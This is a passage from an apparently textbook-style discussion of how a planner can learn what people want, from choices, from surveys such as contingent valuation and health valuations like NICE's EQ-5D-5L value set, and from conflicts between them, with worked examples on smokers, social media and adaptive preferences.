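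Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that these arguments require only a small concession. The theorist has to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so Sam chose a spoonful of what looked like avocado. Preference can still be a pattern in choices. Beck is not persuaded. One attraction of the behavioural definition is that it lets economists ignore the details of psychology, but Beck points out that they can do this just as well if they treat a preference as whatever state of mind plays the right part in producing choices.

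Thoma's approach also limits what a planner can learn from past choices. In another of her examples, someone drinks coffee one day and tea the next, because they want to stay calm for an important meeting. The choices look inconsistent until the options are described as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". But the more detailed the descriptions are, the fewer past choices apply to any new case. If every occasion counted as a different option, nobody could be inconsistent, and a planner could learn nothing from past choices.

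For a planner, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that an observer has to know something about what Sam believed before drawing conclusions from what he ate, and sales records don't include his beliefs.

### Why planners should still watch what people do

Despite all this, choices have an advantage over the reports in the previous section, because they are expensive to fake. A parent can falsely tell a survey that towels matter three times as much as nappies and lose nothing, but to convince someone watching the shop, the parent would have to spend money on unwanted towels and go short of nappies. As with the Wharton students, one household among many would gain little from faking its choices, but one of three airlines bidding for landing slots might gain a lot.

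People also use knowledge an observer doesn't have. The parent knows that the baby's skin is sore, that a cousin is about to pass on some old towels and that the washing machine is broken. All of this affects what goes in the basket, and the parent never has to write it down or even notice every reason. This was Hayek's point about prices, applied to a single shopper. Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that because people act to get what they want, we can work out their particular wants from what they do. Sam's wasabi shows that this is too strong, but such mistakes are probably rarer with things people buy every week, since they soon find out what they have bought.

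Both advantages are greatest when people choose deliberately. An employee who filled in a form to save 10 per cent of their pay probably had a reason, and will feel the difference every payday. The company learns much less from someone who stayed at 3 per cent. It could learn more by making all new employees pick a rate before their first payday, though some of them would just tick the first box.

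## What do people's own statements reveal?

Most Americans will never visit Prince William Sound in Alaska, but many would give up some money to keep oil off its beaches. Economists call the value they place on the coast passive-use value. People can hold it without buying anything or going anywhere, so it doesn't show up in purchases, wages or house prices. A planner who leaves it out of the objective function treats it as zero, while one who forbids all harm to the coast treats it as unlimited. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, defends surveys as a practical way to avoid both extremes.

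Health services also rely on surveys, because a year without pain has no market price. "Utility" again means preference, measured sometimes in money and sometimes in years of life.

### A vote on paper

A contingent valuation survey asks people what they would pay for something if the government went ahead with a particular plan. In Carson's account of a good survey, the interviewer describes a problem and a believable plan to address it, and explains that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, usually through a tax or a utility bill. The interviewer then names a price and asks whether the respondent would support the plan. Researchers randomly vary the price between respondents.

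Take the factory filter that costs 1,000 and would clean the air for 300 households. Suppose a third of the households hear a price of 2, a third hear 5 and a third hear 10, and that 80, 60 and 20 per cent of them say yes. Then about 20 per cent of households would pay at least 10, another 40 per cent would pay at least 5 but not 10, and another 20 per cent at least 2 but not 5. If the planner counts everyone at the bottom of their range, the average is

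0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

For 300 households that makes 1,320, so the filter is worth buying.

Each household revealed only whether its value was above or below one price. We can therefore learn a fair amount about the average from the survey, but very little about any particular household. The average also depends on how much the keenest households would pay. If the 20 per cent who accepted a price of 10 would pay 30, the average is 8.4, which is consistent with the answers.

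A discrete choice experiment gets more information from each person by asking them to choose between options that differ in several ways. One card might offer half the smoke for a tax of 4, half the smoke and no noise at night for a tax of 7, or no change and no tax. A statistical model then uses people's choices on many such cards to give each feature a number of points. The usual model assumes that the chance of someone picking an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total points. If quiet nights add 0.6 points and each unit of tax takes away 0.2, quiet nights are worth 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 units of tax. Careless answers make all the points smaller, but the ratio stays about the same. The simplest version also assumes that the points for different features add up, which would be wrong for things like the sewing machine and its bench.

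### The Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound. According to Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), it spilled over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and polluted 1,300 miles of shoreline. One estimate put the recreational losses at only $4 million. The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) later published in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. They asked a national sample about a plan to prevent another spill like it, using a 39-page questionnaire and 24 pages of maps, photographs and cards. They estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion for the plan, or a little over $30 per household.

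Alaska shared the results with Exxon, which settled for about the same total. The match isn't evidence that the estimate was right, because the two sides also disagreed about the legal limits on Exxon's liability, and no court ruled on the method. The plan seems to have been a good one. The US Coast Guard adopted a version that included escort tugs for tankers, and Carson reports that the tugs have since had to take control of a tanker four times.

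Exxon had meanwhile sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government then asked a panel of experts, chaired by the Nobel prize-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to settle the matter. It is known as the NOAA panel, after the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) gave the method cautious support as a reasonable starting point for courts.

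The panel set strict conditions for surveys meant for use in court. It wanted professional interviewers to question people in person, and at least 1,000 respondents for a yes-or-no question. As Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) discuss in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, it also wanted researchers to frame the question as a referendum and let people say that they wouldn't vote. Researchers also had to describe a larger amount of the good to one group than to another, and show that the first group would pay more. Meeting these conditions is very expensive, which is part of the appeal of having language models answer surveys in people's place.

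### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The last condition, a scope test, addressed a worry that people have a certain sum in mind for good causes and will offer it whatever the survey describes. The best-known evidence comes from 1991, when researchers stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia. They asked how much each household would pay in higher prices so that oil companies could put wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl were dying. Each shopper read one of three versions of the survey, with about 400 shoppers per version.

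| Birds saved each year | Average offer per household | Offer per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

These averages leave out 29 per cent of the responses, mostly because people gave no figure, offered zero in protest or named an implausibly large sum.

An optimiser using these numbers could value a hundred separate programmes that each save 2,000 birds at a total of $8,000 per household, but a single programme that saves the same 200,000 birds at only $88.

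Carson replies that the shoppers had also read what share of the bird population the nets would save. It was "much less than 1%" in the first version, "less than 1%" in the second and "about 2%" in the third. Someone who cares about the population's survival rather than each duck could reasonably see little difference. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the population, people offered noticeably more for the larger share. This is a good defence of the shoppers. It also means that many people may have been valuing the population when the original researchers thought they were asking about individual birds, and a planner could misread people's answers in the same way.

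Other surveys have passed scope tests. A 1997 review by Carson found 30 in which people offered significantly more for the larger good. In two large surveys with in-person interviews, one about the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, offers for the larger good were almost double those for the smaller. But a survey passes if people offer more for the larger good, even if the difference is the wrong size, and nobody knows what the right size is. As Carson points out, it needn't be proportional, since a second clean beach may matter less than the first.

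In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman prefers a stricter test. Suppose one group says it would pay 30 to save Prince William Sound. A second group, told that Prince William Sound has already been saved, says it would pay 30 to save a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. A third group says it would pay 35 to save both. Anyone who would really pay 30 and then another 30 should be willing to pay 60 for both at once, because they would be buying the same things. Hausman expects surveys to fail the test in roughly this way.

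Carson objects that the second group has to imagine having already received and paid for the first good, which is hard to do. He also cites an experiment in which students failed the same kind of test with coffee and pizza. So surveys may be no worse than purchases in this respect, but the value of saving two coasts would still depend on whether the planner added up two surveys or ran one.

### Does it matter that nobody pays?

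People may also promise more than they would pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Carson cites a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues, which covered experiments that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and a few very large ratios made the mean higher. Adjusting by the median would change the decision about the filter, since 1,320 divided by 1.35 is about 978, just below the cost.

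Carson doubts that these experiments tell us much about good surveys. The subjects were often students, and the researchers told them repeatedly that their answers would affect nothing. He prefers a comparison he and three colleagues made in 1996 between survey estimates and estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing or how much more they pay for a house in a nicer area. Over 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the behaviour-based ones. This is reassuring for fishing sites, but the same check is impossible for passive-use value because there is no behaviour to compare. Estimates based on behaviour also have errors of their own. Carson also acknowledges a publication bias. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, so each side can find studies to cite.

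A few American surveys have used almost the same wording as a real ballot measure. Kling and colleagues think the survey results match the actual votes quite well. Carson adds that the surveys understate support if researchers count "don't know" as "no", as they usually do.

Carson thinks it matters most whether respondents believe their answers will have consequences. He and Theodore Groves, one of the economists behind the VCG rule, worked out when a respondent does best by answering honestly. Respondents must believe that the government might take notice of the survey and could make them pay if the plan goes ahead. The question must be a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't affect later offers. Suppose the tax for the filter is 5. A household that values clean air at 8 can only gain by making the filter more likely, so it should say yes. A household that values it at 3 should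 say no, because it would lose if the filter went ahead. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when at least three outcomes are possible.

Other questions create different incentives. If a charity asks whether people would donate towards a new filter, anyone who wants the filter has a reason to say yes, so that the appeal goes ahead, and then leave the donating to others. When researchers ask for the most a household would pay, as in the bird survey, the household has a reason to exaggerate if it thinks its answer won't affect its own bill, and to understate if it thinks it will.

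Even when the right question gives people a reason to answer honestly, it gives them little reason to think carefully about their answer. One respondent in a thousand, like one voter in an election, is unlikely to change the decision, so few people will spend an evening working out whether clean air is worth 4 or 6 to them. Respondents also have to believe that the government is really considering the plan. This limits what a planner can ask about, because a government can't seriously consider every plan that an optimiser might search through.

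### To pay or to accept

Instead of willingness to pay, a planner could ask about willingness to accept, the least money a person would take to go without something. The answers are usually much higher. In a 2002 meta-analysis, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay, and Carson notes that the gap was similar whether or not real money was involved.

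Some of this gap is rational. A household with 500 in savings can pay at most 500 to protect the only well in its village, but it might refuse any sum to give the well up. If there were another well next door, the household would pay little and accept little. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be large for public goods with few substitutes. Psychologists add that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Kling and colleagues point out that the gap also tends to widen once the analysis accounts for time, for example because people might learn more by waiting.

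Even if the gap is rational, the planner still has to pick a figure. Suppose the filter is already running and scrapping it would save the factory 3,000. The 300 households would pay 4.4 each to keep it, or 1,320 in total, so by that measure the factory should scrap it. But if they would want 15 each to accept losing it, the total is 4,500 and the factory should keep it. Which figure to use depends on whether the households are entitled to clean air, and no survey of their preferences can settle that.

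Carson considers willingness to accept the correct measure in theory for damage that has already happened, but surveys usually ask about willingness to pay. In *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, Doshi argues that the standard advice to ask about willingness to pay is often wrong in claims for environmental damage.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Jerry Hausman and the economist Peter Diamond criticised contingent valuation in 1994. Diamond then thought the method hopeless, while Hausman was only dubious. By 2012 Hausman agreed with Diamond. He thought the problem of scope was probably the hardest to solve, because he believed respondents often have no settled preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted public decisions to give these surveys no weight. Congress could decide without them, or trustees could work out the cost of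 restoring the damaged habitat.

Carson thinks restoration costs are not directly connected to what the public values. Taken to an extreme, the habitat method would let someone destroy every wetland in San Francisco Bay in return for restoring some prairie in Nebraska. He accepts that many surveys are poor, but argues that the problems that remain in good ones also appear in market data. Hausman finds this exasperating because each time a study fails a test, its defenders blame bad practice.

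Carson led the economic part of the government's case against Exxon, and Hausman edited the book of research that Exxon had sponsored. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman's arguments in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim that the question was settled in favour of surveys. Governments have continued to use surveys. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010, a national survey supported spending at least $17.2 billion to prevent similar damage to the Gulf of Mexico.

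Hausman's objection about adding up matters little when a planner is judging a single project, but a great deal when an optimiser has to add up the values of thousands. Refusing to use any number doesn't help the optimiser either, unless somebody replaces it with a constraint, such as a rule that every tanker must have an escort tug.

### Seven good years

Health services use surveys to compare treatments for very different illnesses. Oregon tried this around 1990, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, does it now. The surveys place states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) lists discrete choice experiments, the standard gamble and the time trade-off among the most common methods.

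In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 90 per cent, and full health is worth 1 and death 0, the state is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

In a time trade-off, the person gives up years of life instead. Suppose someone finds 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with constant back pain. If a healthy year has a value of 1 and a year with back pain has a value of *v*, then 10 × *v* = 7 × 1, so *v* is 0.7.

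The same person could give both answers. Someone who is afraid of dying tomorrow will demand good odds in the gamble, which pushes the value up. The time trade-off avoids that problem but assumes that every year counts equally. If each year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the 7 healthy years are worth 6.03 and the 10 years of back pain are worth 8.03 × *v*, so *v* is 0.75 rather than 0.7.

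People consider some states worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer can add 10 healthy years before the 10 bad ones and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good as all 20. If the person answers 4, then 10 + 10 × *v* = 4, so *v* is −0.6.

### The new British values

NICE measures health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A value set is a formula that turns each state into a number.

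Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, produced the latest value set from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults across the UK. Each person valued ten health states, and together they covered 102. The researchers excluded answers that people flagged as ones they would reconsider. A statistical model estimated the values of the other 3,023 states by subtracting an amount for each problem according to its level. The task is possible only because five areas of health with four levels of problem each need just 20 such amounts. Even so, Schneider cites work suggesting that estimating 20 amounts accurately takes about 1,000 people, because each interview provides so little information.

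The worst state had a value of −0.567, compared with −0.285 in an earlier value set for England, published in 2018. NICE had declined to use the earlier set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the interviews and the modelling, though the reviewers' findings remain contested. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied both sets to the same 7,169 people's questionnaires. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the England set, but among people who described their health as very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313. No external standard shows which set is more accurate.

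NICE adopted the UK set on 27 August 2026. It replaced values from 1990s interviews that used an older, three-level questionnaire. The new values give more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that they are also higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate problems.

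That affects which treatments look worth buying. NICE counts benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by their value. Suppose a skin cream costs £40,000 over ten years and raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8. It adds 2 QALYs, at £20,000 each. If the new values for the same two health states are 0.75 and 0.87, it adds only 1.2 QALYs, at about £33,300 each. A cancer drug that adds two years of life at 0.6 provides 1.2 QALYs under the old values, but 1.5 if the new value of those years is 0.75.

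NICE (2026) reported the same pattern in an analysis of 39 past decisions. With no change in the medicines or the patients, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent for cancer medicines and rose by a median of 59 per cent for medicines for other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, that improve patients' lives without extending them. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the body found similar effects in 71 appraisals and warned that some patients could lose access to medicines. NICE won't reopen old decisions just because of the new values.

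NICE thinks the new values more accurately reflect what the public cares about today. But the interviewers asked people to imagine their own health. OHE points out that when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on people near the end of life, many say it should put improving their quality of life ahead of extending their lives. The new values tend to favour extending life.

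## When choices and statements disagree, which should count?

People who use an app every day may also be willing to pay for it to disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to switch off their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university were getting a similar offer. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to switch off together.

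| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need, if others had an offer too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users would pay, for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

These answers could have real consequences. For the first question, the researchers would pick an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if their answer implied they would accept. As under the VCG rule, the answer could affect whether a deal went ahead but not its price. The joint switch-off was less certain because it would happen only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, according to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier paper on the same research. Participants put the chance of that at about 45 per cent for Instagram, and those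 who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

Both answers can be sincere because they compare different situations. Suppose Ann gives the average answers about TikTok, and let 0 be the value she places on life on a campus without it. Life with everyone on TikTok, including her, is worth −24 to her, and life as the only person not on it is worth −79. She would need to be paid 55 to leave by herself, but would pay 24 for everybody to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed, and 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

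If a planner valued TikTok by how much users would need to be paid to quit on their own, the planner would count $55 per user in its favour, even though the average user would pay for TikTok not to exist. Ranking posts by engagement has the same flaw. Users disagree a lot, though. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on its existence, compared with 60 per cent for TikTok. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent said yes for Instagram and 33 per cent for TikTok, which reverses the order.

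In principle, a planner can deal with the trap by asking about the right situation. It is harder to know what to do when someone's choices and statements about the same thing conflict.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Tom pays 15 for a pack of cigarettes every day and says he wants to quit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that about two thirds of American smokers in 2022 wanted to quit and about half had tried in the past year, but fewer than one in ten had succeeded. A planner has to decide whether the shop below Tom's flat should sell cigarettes. "Utility" could mean either preference or wellbeing, and the dispute is partly about which one the planner should use.

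If Tom's choices count more than his statements, the shop should sell him cigarettes. He spends 15 a day on them, and he may say he wants to quit only to please his doctor. Following his choices protects him from officials who just disapprove of smoking. But Tom has also spent 60 on nicotine patches and asked the shopkeeper not to serve him, so the planner still has to decide which of his choices to follow.

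A person's choice can also be a poor guide to what somebody else should choose for them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of a woman who splits some money equally with another person because she would feel responsible for an unequal split, but who would prefer a third party to give her all of it. The paper points out that a planner who copied her choice would wrongly conclude that an equal split was best for her.

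The economist John Harsanyi proposed using informed preferences instead. In 1977 he defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If Tom thinks smoking will cost him a few months of life, and the likely figure is nearer ten years, learning this might settle what he prefers. But if he already knows the risks, the planner has to decide whether Tom is in the right state of mind when he is calm, or when he wants a cigarette and can vividly imagine enjoying it. Most people would say when he is calm, but this is their judgement about Tom rather than a fact he lacked.

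### Following only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without true preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the planner leaves the question open. Bernheim and Rangel treat circumstances such as the time of the decision or the order of goods on a shelf as conditions of choosing, not as part of what the person gets.

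Suppose Tom would choose in the morning not to smoke that evening, but when evening comes he would choose to smoke. Neither option is then unambiguously better for him. But if he would always rather pay 14 than 15 for the same pack, the planner can at least conclude that paying 14 is better for him.

This standard can leave some options unranked, but it can't rank them in a cycle. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The person would then never choose B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. Offered all three, they couldn't choose any of them, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people always choose something from any such menu (which may include doing nothing).

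Bernheim and Rangel also allow the planner to discard some choices before applying the standard. Some people would discard Tom's evening choice because craving clouds his judgement, while others would discard his morning choice because he can't properly appreciate a cigarette twelve hours ahead. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle which choice to discard, so their standard leaves the planner without an answer about the shop.

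An optimiser can sometimes find the best plan without an exact value of *w*. If parents' choices in different circumstances imply values between 0.8 and 1.6, the workshop should make 33.3 towels and 33.3 nappies whichever value is right. If they imply values between 1.5 and 2.5, the best plan could be to make only towels, depending on the value, so somebody has to decide which value to use.

### Wanting to want something else

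Tom has a preference about his own preferences, since he wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't want it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict like this with one who is happy to be addicted. If preferences of this kind count most, the planner should help Tom quit and leave a contented smoker alone, even if the two buy the same cigarettes. The planner can tell them apart only by listening to what they say or by noticing other evidence, such as Tom's nicotine patches.

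But people can also pick up such preferences from those who look down on them. A gay man who grew up hearing that his desires were sinful may wish he didn't have them, and it would be cruel for a planner to favour that wish over the desires themselves. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more general objection in 1975. A wish about a desire is just one more desire, so the planner needs a further reason to treat it as what the whole person wants. For Tom, the reason might be that he would still want to quit after years of thinking about it, but then the planner is back to something like Harsanyi's rule.

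### Adding up how people feel

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, which a person's choices reveal, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, added up over time. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same 60 seconds were followed by 30 more in which the water warmed by about a degree but still hurt. About two thirds of the volunteers chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain. They seem to have remembered how it ended better than how long it lasted. A planner who followed their choice would cause them extra pain.

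For Tom, the answer depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose his mood averages 6 out of 10 while he smokes. If he quits, it drops to 4 for four weeks and then settles at 6.5. Summing his weekly averages over eight weeks, quitting totals 42, compared with 48 for smoking. The totals are equal at 20 weeks, and after a year quitting is ahead by 328 to 312.

Smoking offers some evidence that people's choices don't always show what is best for them. In 2005, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in American and Canadian surveys that people who were likely to smoke became happier when cigarette taxes rose. If smokers' purchases showed what was best for them, a higher price should have made them worse off.

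### Would people choose what makes them happier?

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested how often people would choose something other than what they expect to make them happier. They presented hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most participants said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time.

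The mismatches mostly went in one direction. Among the Cornell students who expected the jobs to differ in happiness, 23 per cent would take the money although they thought they would be happier with more sleep, and only 1 per cent would do the reverse. When choosing between following their interests and a more practical career, 35 per cent chose the practical career despite expecting to be less happy, and 3 per cent did the opposite. But when the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5 per cent gave mismatched answers. A planner could therefore use expected happiness to predict choices of fruit, but would predict career choices much less accurately.

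Only 7 per cent of students said that any of these mismatches was a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret one. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any other single factor, but a sense of purpose, control over their life, their family's happiness and social status also helped to explain them. Many people seem willing to give up some happiness for other things they care about.

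The choices were only hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions probably exaggerated the gap. When separate groups answered them, the average difference in the share favouring an option was 7.4 percentage points instead of 10.8. The gap also depended on the wording. In Denver, choices and answers disagreed 11 per cent of the time when people were asked which option would make them "more satisfied with life", compared with 17 per cent when they were asked about happiness. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), a later survey of 561 American medical students about their choice of hospital training, also found that life satisfaction matched choices more closely than feelings of happiness did.

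Benjamin and colleagues also asked some participants which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. So conflicts like Tom's are common even when nicotine isn't involved.

### The agent inside the shell

Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Many treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No psychologist has found this inner agent or explained how it would form its preferences.

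Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is a version of Joe with the same feelings but none of his limitations, so he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He would make the same choice wherever the cake stood if those facts and feelings settled which was better, but Infante and colleagues know of no reason to think that they must. If they don't, Joe has no hidden preference for the planner to recover.

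Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as overpaying for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also allow that a model of the mind as two competing systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their objection to correcting Tom's choices is therefore weaker than their objection to correcting Joe's.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended correcting preferences, replied that this doesn't require an inner agent. In his example, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge. He concluded that she would avoid binges if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman was still implicitly relying on such an agent. His example is convincing because almost everything else about the woman counts against the binges.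 But she could also become consistent by caring less about her health, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer that she give up the binges instead.

In 2016 Bernheim offered a more modest approach that corrects only misunderstandings about what the options are and what they lead to. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and the red box contains apples, so a planner can say she would be better off with the red box. But if she knows what apples and pears are like, an economist has no objective grounds for overruling her taste for apples.

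Sugden accepts the example of the boxes but objects to a harder case from Bernheim's research, about people who don't understand compound interest. Suppose someone invests 100 at 7 per cent a year for 30 years, which will pay out about 761. She may value this investment differently when told the interest rate than when told the payout. Bernheim and his co-researchers trust her valuation of the payout more. Sugden thinks the two descriptions are like two languages, with neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that ordinary people work out a payout before deciding how they feel about an investment.

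Sugden's point is good if she has no particular payout in mind. But if she adds 7 for each year and expects 310, she is wrong about how much money she will get. A planner could find out which is the case by asking her what she expects.

Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives Sugden's criticism if the planner starts from a person's current interests and asks where well-informed reasoning would lead. Sugden replies that what matters to people may change with the context as much as what they buy does. He would rather give people opportunities than try to work out what they want. A 30-year-old can sensibly want a larger pension without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise or on nursing care. This works well for money, which she can use for almost anything, but the workshop's planner still has to decide whether to give people the opportunity to have towels or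 nappies. Each student also already had the opportunity to quit TikTok individually, but they had no way to quit together.

### Answers made up on the spot

Bernheim thinks it likely that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of how well things are going. He weighs these feelings up only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what he happens to notice.

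Experiments on preference reversals support this idea. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the first in 1971. In a later version, people were offered an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 or a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. About 70 per cent chose the safer bet, but about two thirds put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when naming a price. A planner would favour the safer bet after watching people choose and the riskier bet after asking for prices. Repeating both tasks with a million people wouldn't show which result to use, so the problem is identification, not a lack of data.

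Infante and colleagues describe a similar problem with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Bernheim would accept the whole range. If the same person had given both values, a planner could then say that a mug is worth making for them if it costs $2 and not if it costs $8, but would have to leave the question undecided at $5.

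New products raise a related problem. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because the product partly created the preference for it. But Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. They evidently wanted music on the move and may just not have imagined a better way to get it. A planner could have tested demand by lending a few hundred people a prototype for a month. This would have worked less well for TikTok, because a small trial wouldn't have shown what it was like to be the only student without it.

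### Getting used to having little

People may also learn to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already narrowed to what is available.

Sen often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In an area near Calcutta, 48.5 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Yet widows in India tended to get less food and medical care. A planner who sent doctors where people reported the most illness would have sent them to the widowers.

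The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew on similar cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One was Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum listed ten capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, including bodily health, play and some control over one's surroundings. She wants governments to guarantee a minimum of each, even to people who would settle for less. For an optimiser, these minimums would be constraints.

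Critics such as Uma Narayan and Serene Khader think outsiders are too quick to assume that poor women have internalised their own oppression. Jayamma may have wanted equal pay but known that complaining would cost her the job. A planner could partly test this by offering her equal pay without the risk. If she took it at once, that would show she had kept quiet because she had few options rather than because she didn't want more.

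The same suspicion could lead a planner to ignore people who really are doing well. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the general public imagines. Some may have lowered their expectations, but others have found that life in a wheelchair is better than they feared. NICE uses the public's values, so it doesn't account for either kind of adjustment.

### Preference, pleasure or a list

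Most of the rules so far use preferences to find out what is good for people. Hausman thinks preferences are useful evidence of wellbeing when people know the facts, reason well and are choosing for their own benefit, but that wellbeing doesn't consist in satisfying preferences, even well-informed ones. On this view, Tom's purchases are evidence of what is good for him, and a planner should ignore them if there is reason to think he was misinformed, reasoned badly or wasn't buying for his own benefit.

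But philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. In 1984 Derek Parfit divided theories of wellbeing into three groups, according to whether a life goes well because the person gets what they want, because it contains more pleasure than pain, or because it contains things that are good for anyone, such as knowledge, friendship and health. A planner would need different information for each theory, and could arrive at different plans even for the workshop.

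| What wellbeing is | What the planner learns | *w* | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what one wants | Parents would give up 1.5 nappies for a towel | 1.5 | 33.3 of each |
| Pleasure | A towel adds 30 pleasant minutes; a nappy spares a baby 75 unpleasant ones | 0.4 | 50 nappies |
| A list of goods | A towel lets an older child take swimming lessons, which the list's author counts as worth 2.5 nappies | 2.5 | 50 towels |

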